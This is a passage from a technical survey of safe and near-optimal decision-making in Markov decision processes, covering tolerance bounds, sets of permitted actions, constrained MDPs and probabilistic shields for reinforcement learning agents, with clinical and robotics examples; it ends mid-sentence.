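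No higher cap is safe in every MDP, because an action may lead straight back to the same state, and the agent may then repeat it forever. But the rule applies this worst case to every action. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, so the cap is 0.1. Suppose an agent passes through a certain state at most once, and one action there has a gap of 0.5. A policy that takes that action and is otherwise optimal never loses more than 0.5, half the tolerance, but the rule rejects it.

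A more flexible rule gives each state its own allowance *b*(*s*), between 0 and ε. With floors of V* − *b*, the one-step check permits an action if

$$g(s,a)\ \le\ b(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s').$$

An action may use whatever part of the current state's allowance is not reserved for the states that follow. To permit the mistake of 0.5, we can set the allowance to 0.5 in every state that can follow the mistake and keep the allowance at 1 elsewhere. The limit in the state where the mistake occurs is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, but the limit in the later states falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Permitting a larger mistake in one state can therefore lower the limit in others, and the tolerance alone does not determine how to set the allowances.

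### The worst case over a list

Milani Fard and Pineau thought doctors would resist software that prescribed a single treatment, particularly when several were almost equally good. They wanted the software to offer as many options as possible without risking a poor outcome. They call a list of permitted actions a non-deterministic policy, and Tang and colleagues call it a set-valued policy. Unlike a randomised policy, the list assigns no probabilities to its actions. The user may choose among them in any way, so the guarantee has to cover the worst choices.

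The worst-case value of a list Π is the lowest expected return that a user can end up with by keeping to it:

$$V^\Pi(s)=\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\Pi(s')\Big].$$

Finding the worst permitted policy is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. One removes the unlisted actions, reverses the sign of every reward and finds the best policy, which is the worst one under the original rewards.

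Milani Fard and Pineau set the tolerance as a proportion of the optimal value, so a list meets the bound if $V^\Pi(s)\ge(1-\varepsilon)V^*(s)$ in every state. They chose this form because it made the derivations cleaner. Tang and colleagues give the clinical reason that a loss may hardly matter to a healthy patient but be devastating to a sick one, whose prospects are already worse. The proportional form requires nonnegative optimal values.

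Adding an action to a list never raises its worst-case value, because every earlier choice is still available. If a list breaks the bound, so does every list that contains it. A list is maximal if it meets the bound and adding any other action would break the bound.

The conservative list contains every action that passes the one-step check with the floors (1−ε)V*. There is only one such list, because the check considers each action separately. In terms of the gap, its condition is

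$$g(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,r(s,a).$$

An action's allowance is thus proportional to its immediate reward. An action with no immediate reward is on the conservative list only if it is optimal. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where researchers often reward only the patient's eventual survival.

### Two actions that cannot both be permitted

An example is a chain of two decisions with γ = 1 and a tolerance of 10%, in which each state has a best action and one alternative.

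| State | Best action pays | Spare action pays | Next | Optimal value | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0 | s2 | 10 | 9 |
| s2 | 9 | 8.1 | end | 9 | 8.1 |

If the list permits the spare action only in s2, the worst return is 8.1 from s2 and 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 from s1, which meets both floors. If it permits the spare action only in s1, the worst return from s1 is 0 + 9 = 9, which also meets the floor. If it permits both, the worst return from s1 is 0 + 8.1 = 8.1, which is below the floor. There are two maximal lists, each with three actions, and neither permits all the qualifying policies.

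The conservative list is the one that includes the spare action in s2. That action passes the one-step check because its score of 8.1 exactly equals the floor. The spare action in s1 fails because it scores 0 + 8.1 = 8.1, below the floor of 9.

The chain appears to be a counterexample to Milani Fard and Pineau's remark that every maximal list contains the conservative list. They argue that one can always add the conservative actions to a list that meets the bound. But the maximal list with the spare action in s1 lacks the spare action in s2, and adding it breaks the bound. They overlook that the conservative actions are safe together with one another, but not necessarily with riskier actions in earlier states.

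*MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, an earlier conference paper by Milani Fard and Pineau, describes a chain in which each of the first two states has an extra action that lowers the return by 3, and the third state offers a choice between rewards of 100 and 99. With a tolerance of 5%, the conservative list permits the choice of 99. Either of the extra actions can be added to it, but not both, since 99 − 6 is less than 95. This example does not show the problem, because both maximal lists happen to contain the conservative one.

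The counterexample also works with discounting. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.8 and a tolerance of 15%, the floors are 106.25 on a full battery and 85 on a low one. The conservative list permits going steadily on a full battery and both actions on a low one. A different maximal list permits both actions on a full battery but only pressing on when low, and its worst-case values are 106.7 when full and 90 when low. This list cannot also permit recharging, the optimal action on a low battery, because the robot could then follow "rush, recharge", which is worth only 100 from a full battery and so falls below the floor.

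The number of maximal lists can be very large. Suppose a chain has 20 states, each with a spare action that reduces the total reward by 1, and the additive tolerance is 10. Each maximal list permits the spare action in ten of the states, so there are 184,756 of them. A monitor could avoid choosing between them by tracking how much of the tolerance the agent has used, as the history-dependent shields in the next section do.

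### Searching for the largest list

Faced with many maximal lists, Milani Fard and Pineau look for the one with the most actions in total. Their first method is a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each state and action, an unknown *x*(*s*,*a*) is 1 if the action is on the list and 0 if not. The solver also chooses a number *V*(*s*) for each state. It makes the list as long as possible, subject to three conditions:

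$$V(s)\ge(1-\varepsilon)V^*(s),\qquad \sum_a x(s,a)\ge 1,$$
$$V(s)\ \le\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+M\big(1-x(s,a)\big).$$

For a listed action, the last term is zero, and the inequality is the one-step check with *V* as the floors. For an unlisted action, the large constant *M* makes the inequality true regardless of the other numbers. Solving the program therefore gives both a list and its certificate. In the chain above, the certificate values are 9.1 and 8.1 for the list with the spare action in s2, and 9 and 9 for the other list.

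The second method is a search that starts from the conservative list, adds one action at a time, and computes the worst-case value after each addition. When an addition breaks the bound, the search abandons that branch, because every longer list on the branch would break the bound too. In tests on small random MDPs, the running time of both methods grew exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, but the search's grew more slowly, and it could handle a few hundred pairs. A looser tolerance slowed the search but made little difference to the integer program.

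The counterexample matters for the search, which only adds actions to the conservative list and so cannot reach a maximal list that lacks any of that list's actions. In the two-state chain, the search still returns a list of the largest size, because both maximal lists have three actions. But suppose s1 had two spare actions with reward 0 instead of one. The list with all three actions in s1 and only the best one in s2 would have four actions and still guarantee 9. The search would stop at the conservative list, which has three actions, although Milani Fard and Pineau state that it returns the largest list. The integer program would find the four-action list.

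The search checks the worst case each time, so any list it returns still meets the bound. Only the claim about size is wrong. Milani Fard and Pineau mention that the search can start from other lists, which could fix this. Every list that meets the bound contains at least one policy that has a single action per state and also meets the bound. Starting once from each such policy would therefore reach every maximal list, though there may be exponentially many starting points. Starting only from an optimal policy is not enough, as the robot's second list shows.

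Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that finding the largest list was NP-complete but had no proof. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues settled a closely related question in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015). They wanted machine controllers that keep working if an action unexpectedly becomes unavailable, so they too looked for lists instead of single policies. In their version, the designer sets a penalty for forbidding each action, and the aim is to keep the total penalty low while guaranteeing a certain expected reward.

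They proved this NP-hard by a reduction from the knapsack problem, in which one must pick the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Here the items are spare actions, each of which has some value to the user and uses up some of the tolerance. Their guarantee applies only from the start state, and their penalties may differ from action to action, so the proof does not directly cover a search for the longest list under a state-wise bound. They also solved the problem by integer programming. Their solvers produce increasingly permissive lists, each with the guarantee, so a user who runs out of time can take the latest one.

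### Randomised policies

Some qualifying policies are not in any of the maximal lists. In the two-state chain, suppose a policy tosses a fair coin in each state to choose between the best action and the spare one. Starting from s1, it loses an average of 0.5 in the first state and 0.45 in the second, for a total of 0.95, which is within the tolerance of 1. Starting from s2, it loses 0.45, which is within the tolerance of 0.9. The policy therefore meets the bound, but it uses both spare actions, and no list that allows both contains only policies that meet the bound.

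When there is a tolerance, linear limits on action probabilities, such as "take the spare action at most half the time", cannot always describe the qualifying set. Under such limits, averaging the action probabilities of two qualifying policies would always give another qualifying policy, but with a tolerance the average can fail to qualify. With no tolerance, qualifying policies use only optimal actions, so their average does too and also qualifies.

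Let the discount factor γ and the additive tolerance both be 1. In state s, the agent can receive a reward of 10 and stop, or move to state A or B for a reward of −1. In A and B, it can receive either 10 or 9 and stop. The optimal value is 10 in all three states, so the lower bound is 9 in each. The following two policies meet the bound.

| Policy | In s | In A | In B | Value from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
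| Via A | move to A | take 10 | take 9 | 9 |
| Via B | move to B | take 9 | take 10 | 9 |
| Equal mixture | A or B, probability 1/2 each | 10 or 9, probability 1/2 each | 10 or 9, probability 1/2 each | 8.5 |

The mixture averages the action probabilities of the other two policies in each state, but it violates the bound. Each original policy takes the better reward in the state it visits, but the mixture sometimes takes the worse one because it chooses its action independently in each state. An agent that tossed a coin once at the start and then followed one of the two policies throughout would still earn 9 from s.

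With fixed floors, averaging two policies that pass the one-step check always gives another that passes, because the check is linear in the action probabilities and applies to each state separately. The problem arises because different qualifying policies may need different floors, and here no single set of floors certifies both policies.

A monitor can recover some of the lost freedom by randomising the list. In the two-state chain, it could toss a coin in each state to decide whether to offer the spare action. A user who took every spare action offered would then lose only 0.95 on average. Dräger and colleagues prove that random lists can permit more than any fixed list. They also show that there may be no most permissive random list. Suppose an agent may wait or finish, finishing earns 1, and there is no discounting. Forbidding waiting on any positive share of visits, such as 1% or 0.1%,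 guarantees that the agent eventually finishes, but never forbidding it does not. Any random list that gives the guarantee can therefore be made more permissive by forbidding waiting less often.

### Lists as advice to people

Milani Fard and Pineau computed lists of treatments for depression, using data from a clinical trial in which more than 4,000 patients went through up to four treatment steps. Each state combined the current step with one of four ranges of a symptom score, and there were 19 treatments. The reward was 1 if the patient went into remission and 0 if not. With no tolerance, the list for the second step had one treatment for each symptom range. With a tolerance of 1.5% it had two for each range, and with 2% it had between two and four.

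The search took 1.4 seconds with no tolerance and about two minutes at 2%. The problem was too large for the integer program, so the experiment gives no independent check that these lists are the longest possible. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest giving doctors the lists for several tolerances side by side. A doctor who trusted the software could use a tight tolerance, and one who preferred their own judgement could use a looser one.

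These lists also inherit any errors in the estimated model. Milani Fard and Pineau tested how stable the lists are by adding random noise to the rewards of small MDPs. With a tolerance of 2%, the lists changed somewhat but not drastically, even when the noise was about as large as the rewards.

A game based on Wikipedia tested whether lists help people, because an experiment with doctors would have been expensive. Players received a target word and had ten clicks to reach as many pages containing it as possible. Clicking on a word ran a search and opened one of the top eight results at random. The computer's model used 20 page topics as states and 20 sets of keywords as actions. Some people played unaided, while others saw pages with highlighted words from a list with a 10% tolerance.

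| Target word | Computer alone | Person alone | Person with hints | p-value for the hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The figures are average numbers of pages found, in groups of 67 to 123 people. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the hints had no effect. For three of the words, people with hints did better than people alone or the computer alone. For "animal", where the computer's model was poor, the hints made no clear difference.

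The evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment covered seven words but produced enough data for only four. With a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons, the p-value must be below 0.0125, and only the result for "marriage" meets that threshold. No group saw hints from the single best action, so the improvement may come from receiving any computer advice rather than from having a choice. Because the highlighted words were only suggestions, the experiment did not test the worst-case guarantee.

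### Learning a list from experience

The methods above need a complete model of the environment. Tang and colleagues developed one that learns from observed transitions and takes much less computation than an exhaustive search. Its rule, which they call near-greedy, permits an action if

$$Q^\Pi(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)V^*(s),$$

where $Q^\Pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking the action once and then making the worst choices on the list. The rule is circular, because the list determines $Q^\Pi$ and $Q^\Pi$ determines the list.

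If no state can recur and no reward is negative, working backwards resolves the circularity. The last states have no future, so their lists depend only on immediate rewards. Once those lists are settled, the worst-case values of the states just before them are known, and so on back to the start. Tang and colleagues prove that this gives exactly one list. The optimal action always passes, so every state has at least one permitted action.

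The resulting list is maximal but not always the longest. The rule always uses the tolerance on the latest states first. In the two-state chain, it therefore permits both actions in s2 and then has to forbid the spare action in s1. On a five-state chain, the near-greedy lists were as long as those from the integer program for most tolerances, and slightly shorter at 3% and 4%.

If states can recur, there may be no list that satisfies the rule. In Tang and colleagues' example, γ = 0.9 and the tolerance is 20%. An agent next to its goal can step right and earn 1, or step left and then come back. If the list forbids stepping left, taking that step once delays the goal by two steps and leaves a value of 0.81. This is above the floor of 0.8, so the rule requires the list to permit the step. But once the list permits it, the worst user steps left every time and never reaches the goal, so the value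 of the step is 0 and the rule requires the list to forbid it.

The learning algorithm keeps an estimate of $Q^\Pi$ for each state and action. After each transition, it uses the current estimates to make a provisional list of actions for the new state. It then updates the estimate for the previous state and action using the worst action on that list, or the best available action if the list is empty. The algorithm also needs the optimal values, which ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate. Tang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the near-greedy list when states never recur and rewards are not negative. In environments with cycles, a related model-based version converged when the tolerance and γ were small, but often kept switching between lists when either was large. They suggest including the time or the number of visits in the state, so that no state occurs twice.

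One experiment compared several rules on an 8 × 8 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave between 0.001 and 0.004. The conservative list contained no alternatives, because at a tolerance of 4% the formula above allows a gap of at most 0.00017. The simple rule that compares $Q^*$ with the floor gave slightly longer lists than the near-greedy rule but violated the bound. The per-step cap on gaps satisfied the bound but permitted fewer actions at tolerances up to 4%.

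Their clinical test used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. The model had 750 states and 25 actions, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the states had more than one permitted action. States with better prospects had more permitted actions on average, perhaps because the choice of treatment matters less for a stable patient.

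Similar doses often appeared on the list as nearly equivalent. Tang and colleagues, who include a critical-care physician, suggest that this makes sense for some patients but not all. In some states, even very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors appeared as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. They suggest these patients may have been so ill that neither option made much difference to survival. An error in the estimated values could produce the same pattern, and a doctor would not regard the two options as interchangeable.

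Two statistical methods estimated the value of following the list for held-out patients at 84.3 and 89.7. The same methods gave 91.6 and 92.2 for the estimated optimal policy, so the loss was about 8% by the first method and 3% by the second. The patients' actual outcomes averaged 73.1. The estimates for the list are averages over all patients, for a policy that spreads its choices over the listed actions and occasionally departs from them. They cannot establish that the worst permitted choices stay within 5% of the optimum from every state. The convergence theorem does not guarantee this either, because death has a negative reward and patients can return to an earlier state.

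### Lists based on statistical significance

The length of the list can also depend on the evidence. Marrero, Lavieri and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, simulate the results of each action many times and permit every action whose average result is not significantly worse than the best action's. Under certain conditions on the model, the permitted treatments form an unbroken range from weaker to stronger, which they expect doctors to find easier to use.

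They applied this to treating high blood pressure over ten years, with 21 combinations of drugs and doses to choose from. For a typical 54-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure, the range contained four to seven combinations, depending on the year. They then estimated how many years of life different ways of choosing a combination would save among 16.72 million American adults aged 50 to 54, compared with no treatment.

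| Choice in each year | Life-years saved (millions) |
|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 3.02 |
| Best treatment in the range | 2.92 |
| Median number of drugs in the range | 2.55 |
| Current clinical guidelines | 1.83 |
| Fewest drugs in the range | 1.75 |

Someone who always chose the fewest drugs would stay within the range every year and still lose 42% of the benefit of treatment. One reason is that the method compares actions as if treatment would be optimal from the following year onwards, so it leaves out the loss from repeating a slightly worse choice. The loss averages about four weeks per adult, which is small relative to a person's remaining life, so a tolerance set as a share of total life expectancy could also permit it.

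Statistical significance is also a poor substitute for a tolerance, because it depends on the number of simulations. With few simulations, the range may include actions that are much worse than the optimal ones. With more simulations, the method can detect smaller differences, and eventually only the optimal actions remain. The length of the list then depends on how precisely Marrero and colleagues estimated each treatment's effect, whereas with a tolerance in units of value, the user sets how much loss to accept.

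## Must the bound hold at every state, or only over the whole run?

If every run starts with a full battery, the delivery robot that goes steadily when full and presses on when low never runs its battery down. It earns the optimal 125, and its danger is 0, so it satisfies a limit on danger measured only from the start. But it violates a limit that applies in every state, because it would be certain to strand itself if its battery were ever low.

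A bound that applies only from the start state is a whole-run bound. Its usual setting is the constrained MDP, which attaches a cost as well as a reward to each step. The agent looks for

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^\pi(s_0)\le c,$$

where $C^\pi(s)$ is the expected total cost of following π from *s*, and *c* is the limit. If entering a bad state costs 1 and ends the run, and everything else is free, then $C^\pi$ is the danger $D^\pi$. Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs shows how to find the best policy by linear programming when the model is known. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in robotics, resource allocation and finance it is more natural to define safety over a whole run than for particular states and actions.

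A policy that keeps its cost within *c* from every state also does so from the start, so every policy that meets a state-wise bound also meets a whole-run bound with the same limit. The whole-run bound may also allow other policies. These can earn more reward by concentrating risk where it brings the most reward, but they can also concentrate risk in states that few runs reach.

### A limit that holds only on average

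*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must go through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is known to be clear. The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and its expected wheel damage must not exceed 5 units.

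If the sensor reports rocks, tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.8 and the expected damage there is 8. If it reports clear ground, the expected damage is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so the optimal policy, which always enters A, has an expected damage of 5, exactly the limit. In half of all runs, the rover enters A after a report of rocks, when the expected damage is 8, although the other tunnel would do none. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

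The policy does satisfy the limit on average. That might be enough for an operator with a thousand rovers and a shared repair budget, because the runs over clear ground offset the others. But an operator with a single rover, who has just read its sensor, has no other runs to offset a bad one.

The rover's plan also works only if the rover doesn't recalculate it partway through. In a simplified version of the example, always choosing A earns 12, and a different first move earns 10. A rover that starts out planning to always choose A but recalculates after a bad report will switch to B, because A now breaks the limit. Its expected earnings are then less than the 10 it would have earned with the other first move.

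Ho and colleagues' remedy is to require that, after every possible history, the cost so far plus the expected future cost is at most *c*. The rover may then enter A only after a clear report, which lowers its expected damage to 1. They prove that if any policy meets these limits, some optimal policy is deterministic, whereas the best policy under a whole-run limit may have to randomise.

The repeated limit can be impossible to meet. If bad luck alone could take the rover to a place where every option has a danger above 5, no policy would qualify, even if this happened only once in a million runs. A bound relative to the lowest achievable danger, as in the third view above, avoids this problem.

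### When the best action depends on where the run began

Without a constraint, one policy is best from every state. Haviv (1996) gave an example where this is no longer true under a constraint on the whole run, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses it in detail. In the example, the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over runs. From the start, it moves with probability 1/2 to a region where it will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state *y* and chooses between two regions. One pays $10 a step and is fairly safe, and the other pays $20 a step with 10% of the time in bad states.

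An agent that starts in *y* should choose the richer region, since 10% is within the limit. An agent that reaches *y* from the start is not allowed to, because the average over runs would be 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which exceeds the limit. It has to accept half the income because of a region it has avoided and can no longer enter.

Chong and colleagues show that the policy is still optimal in *y* if the limit there is changed to what remains after the other runs. The unlucky half of the runs exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points, so the limit in *y* falls from 12.5% to 5%. They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, who blamed the form of the limit itself. They think a constraint should apply only to things the agent can control.

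They also note that the adjusted limit can be unreasonably loose in states that runs rarely reach. Suppose that only 1% of runs reach *y* and the other 99% spend 10% of their time in bad states, 2.5 points below the whole-run limit of 12.5%. The limit in *y* then becomes 12.5% + 99 × 2.5% = 260%, so the agent could spend all its time after reaching *y* in bad states and still meet the whole-run limit.

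The choice of starting states can change the best policy even if every state looks the same to the agent. In an example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), an agent on the left can stay there and receive no reward or points, or move right for a reward of 1 and a penalty point. Once on the right, it receives a reward of 1 and a credit point at every step. Averaged over the starting states, discounted credits must at least equal discounted penalties. With γ = 0.25, moving right earns a total of −1 + 0.25 × 1.33 = −0.67 points, so if all runs start on the left, the agent must stay there forever. If half of them start on the right, where a run earns 1.33 points, those credits outweigh the penalties and the agent on the left should move right immediately.

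### From one limit to a condition in each state

The methods that are easiest to compute and check work one state at a time, and a whole-run limit doesn't say how much cost each state may incur. Chow and colleagues divide it up with a Lyapunov function, a term from control theory for a quantity, like energy, that a system can lose but not gain. They start from a baseline policy π_b that already meets the limit, and look for a list of numbers *L*, one per state, with $L(s_0)\le c$ and

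$$d(s)+\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\ \le\ L(s)\quad\text{in every state},$$

where *d*(*s*) is the cost of a step from *s*. Runs always end, so there is no discount factor. Any new policy that satisfies the same inequality in place of π_b has an expected cost of at most *L*(*s*) from every state. This is the certificate lemma with the direction reversed. From the start state the cost is at most *c*, so the new policy meets the whole-run limit.

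The baseline's expected cost would serve as *L*, but it would waste whatever part of the limit the baseline leaves unused. Chow and colleagues therefore calculate *L* as if the baseline incurred an extra cost in each state. Suppose the limit is five collisions, and the baseline averages one collision in a run of 40 steps. Spreading the unused four evenly gives an extra cost of 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy's immediate cost plus the expected *L* at the next state may then exceed the same sum for the baseline by up to 0.1.

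They also consider choosing the extra costs by linear programming so that their sum is as large as possible. The solution gives the entire unused amount to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state once in 100 runs, the extra cost there is 4/0.01 = 400 collisions, which is no restriction. The resulting policy meets the whole-run limit, but it may cause many collisions in the state where a state-wise bound would matter. The guarantee from each state is *L*(*s*), which must be within *c* only at the start.

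The method also does not guarantee finding the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that the best policy satisfies the conditions if the baseline is close enough to it, but checking this requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from the best policy, which is still unknown. In practice, their algorithm recalculates *L* each time the policy improves. If the model is known, every policy in the sequence meets the limit, and none is worse than the one before.

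The Lyapunov method was tested on a 25 × 25 grid with random obstacles and a limit of five collisions. The version based on policy iteration performed well and met the limit at every density of obstacles. Simpler methods that impose a fixed, cautious condition at each step also met the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. Penalising collisions in the reward gave nearly optimal policies in most settings, but these policies began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. With neural networks and no model, the Lyapunov method started from an unsafe random policy, but once it had found a safe policy, later policies stayed safe.

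In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) first treat the probability of failure as a constraint on the whole problem, then relax it to a notion of "relative safety". The relaxed requirement gives local conditions, so they can choose the action in each state using only information from the states that can follow it.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The Lyapunov method admits only some of the qualifying policies. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with a full record of the run so far, can guarantee safety and still admit them all in every MDP. For every failure limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no cycles in which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

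Their example for a limit of 0.5 starts by sending the agent to one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2. In each room, the agent can take a safe action or one that always leads to the bad state.

| Action in left room | Action in right room | Danger from the start |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| fatal | fatal | 1 |

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which is within the limit. If the shield allows it, it has to block the fatal action in the right room, since otherwise it would allow the policy in the last row. But then it interferes with the policy in the third row, which is also within the limit.

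Memory doesn't help, because the correct answer in the left room depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, and no run visits both. This problem is therefore harder than choosing between maximal lists in the previous section, where a monitor could at least track the agent using up its tolerance over a single run.

For other limits, the proof adds a chance of failure and a chance of success that the agent cannot influence. Call the limit λ and let *x* be the smaller of λ/2 and (1 − λ)/2. The opening move leads straight to the bad state with probability λ − *x*, to each room with probability *x*, and to safety otherwise. One fatal action raises the danger to exactly λ, and two raise it to λ + *x*. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the opening move fails 5% of the time and leads to each room 5% of the time. The theorem excludes a limit of 0, where the classical shield achieves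 both aims, and a limit of 1, where there is nothing to block.

### The same limit in every state

Under a state-wise bound, the limit on the agent's behavior in one room doesn't depend on what it does in the other. If danger must be at most 0.5 in each room as well as at the start, the agent may take the fatal action with probability at most 1/2 in either room. The danger from the start is the average over the rooms, so it cannot exceed 0.5 either. A shield can therefore block all violations, and only violations, by checking the action probabilities in the current room.

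The state-wise limit gives the agent less freedom, which can lower its average reward. Suppose the fatal action gives a reward of 100 in the left room and 1 in the right room before the run ends. Under the whole-run limit, the agent can always take the fatal action on the left and never on the right, for an average reward of 50. Under the state-wise limit, its best option is to take the fatal action with probability 0.5 in both rooms, for an average of 25.25. The danger from the start is 0.5 in both cases.

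Conflicts along a sequence remain. Suppose an agent passes through two states, and in each it can take an optional risk that fails with probability 0.3. With a limit of 0.5 in every state, either risk is acceptable alone. The danger of taking both is

$$0.3+0.7\times 0.3=0.51,$$

which breaks the limit in the first state. No fixed list of actions can permit each risk without also permitting the two together. The best policy again depends on where the run begins. If the first risk pays 10 and the second pays 6, an agent that starts in the first state should take only the first, while an agent that starts in the second state should take the second.

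For agents that don't randomise, a shield with memory resolves this case by allowing the second risk only if the agent has declined the first. But the difficulty of the two rooms can recur later in the run. Suppose an agent that survives the first risk moves to one of two states with equal probability, each with its own optional risk of 0.3. Planning to take the second risk in only one of these states gives a total danger of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405, which is within the limit of 0.5, while planning to take it in both gives 0.51, which is not. Each later state is well within the limit on its own. To enforce the limit in the first state without excluding a safe policy, a shield would again need information about what the agent would have done in the state it didn't reach.

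### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Any shield therefore has to rest on an assumption about the paths that the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues construct two shields from opposite assumptions. The optimistic shield counts the risk that the agent has added on the path it did take, and supposes that it would have been as safe as possible on all others. At each step *k*, the shield adds

$$\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_D(s_k,\pi)-D^*(s_k)\big),$$

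where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to that point and the bracket is the danger that the agent's proposed choice adds. When the sum would exceed the limit minus $D^*(s_0)$, the shield permits only the safest actions.

This works well along a single path. The first optional risk of 0.3 uses up 0.3 of the available 0.5, and the second would use up another 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the shield blocks it. The rule also handles the three-state example on which the δ-shield failed: with the limit at 0.2, it permits the first risky action and blocks the second.

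The optimistic shield allows the fatal action in each of the two rooms, because each adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that always takes the fatal action therefore fails with probability 1. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices seen on any one run are consistent with some safe policy. In their conclusion, Heck and colleagues group it with the shields that guarantee safety, although they prove only this weaker property for it and classify it as unsafe in their experiments.

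The pessimistic shield is computed as if the agent would have taken the greatest possible risks elsewhere. It blocks risky choices until the agent has avoided enough danger on its actual path to bring even this worst case within the limit. This makes every policy safe, but in the two-room example it permits only the safe action, because a fatal choice in the other room counts toward the worst case. The shield can also reject fairly mild risks. In the three-state example, an agent might toss a coin in the first state to decide whether to take the risky action. This adds 0.045 to the danger, and the optimistic shield permits it. The pessimistic shield rejects it, because the agent must lower the worst possible danger of 0.271 by 0.071 and the coin toss lowers it by only 0.0405.

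### Saturated shields

Saturated shields lie between these two. A shield is saturated if it makes every policy safe and no safe shield permits all the same policies and at least one more. For monitors that may use the whole history, a saturated shield is the counterpart of a maximal list.

In the two rooms, there is a saturated shield for every number *p* from 0 to 1. The shield allows the fatal action with probability up to *p* on the left and up to 1 − *p* on the right, so the total danger is at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. With *p* = 1, it permits the policy that takes the fatal action on the left, and with *p* = 0, the one that takes it on the right. The limit alone gives no reason to prefer one value of *p* over another.

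Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute one. Instead, they build towards one step by step, starting with the classical shield and going through a log of past runs, where each entry is a history and the agent's next choice. For each entry, they calculate the danger of the worst policy the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice, and they add the choice if the danger is still within the limit. The order of the log matters because if the fatal action on the left comes first, they will add it and then have to reject the one on the right.

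An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each run. It blocks a new choice when the agent first proposes it, and may allow it in later runs. Heck and colleagues prove that allowing the choice immediately can make the agent unsafe, even though the updated shield is itself safe. In the two-room example, immediate updating would change the original shield to allow the fatal action in the left room if the agent entered that room, or in the right room if it entered that one. The agent would then take the fatal action in whichever room it entered.

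The table gives results for agents that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each cell shows the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Problem | Limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from logs | Built online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
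| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.047; 84% |
| Drone, small grid | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% |
| Drone, large grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0.197; 73% |

The constructed shields never exceeded the permitted risk, and they used most or all of it. The δ-shield was more permissive on the large drone grid and stayed within the limit there, but it broke the limit on two of the other problems, so a designer could not have relied on it. The optimistic shield was no better than the δ-shield in these tests, and the pessimistic shield allowed about as little as the classical shield.

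The constructed shields depend on the full history, so they apply maximum caution to any history that did not appear in their data. A version that uses only the current state was often much stricter, allowing 24% of choices on the small drone grid instead of 66%. It sometimes did better on the power-management problem, where an agent choosing at random had a danger of 0.131, below the limit of 0.2. The version without memory correctly allowed all of that agent's choices, while the history-dependent shield built from logs allowed 84%. In most cases, about 40,000 steps of data brought permissiveness close to its final level.

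### Carrying the remaining allowance

The impossibility theorem concerns a shield that has to judge the choices of an arbitrary agent without knowing its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by making the agent commit to part of its plan. They add to each state a number *q*, the highest probability of failure still allowed from there. The agent starts with *q* equal to the overall limit. At every step, it chooses an action and also an allowance α(*s*′) for each state that might come next, subject to two conditions:

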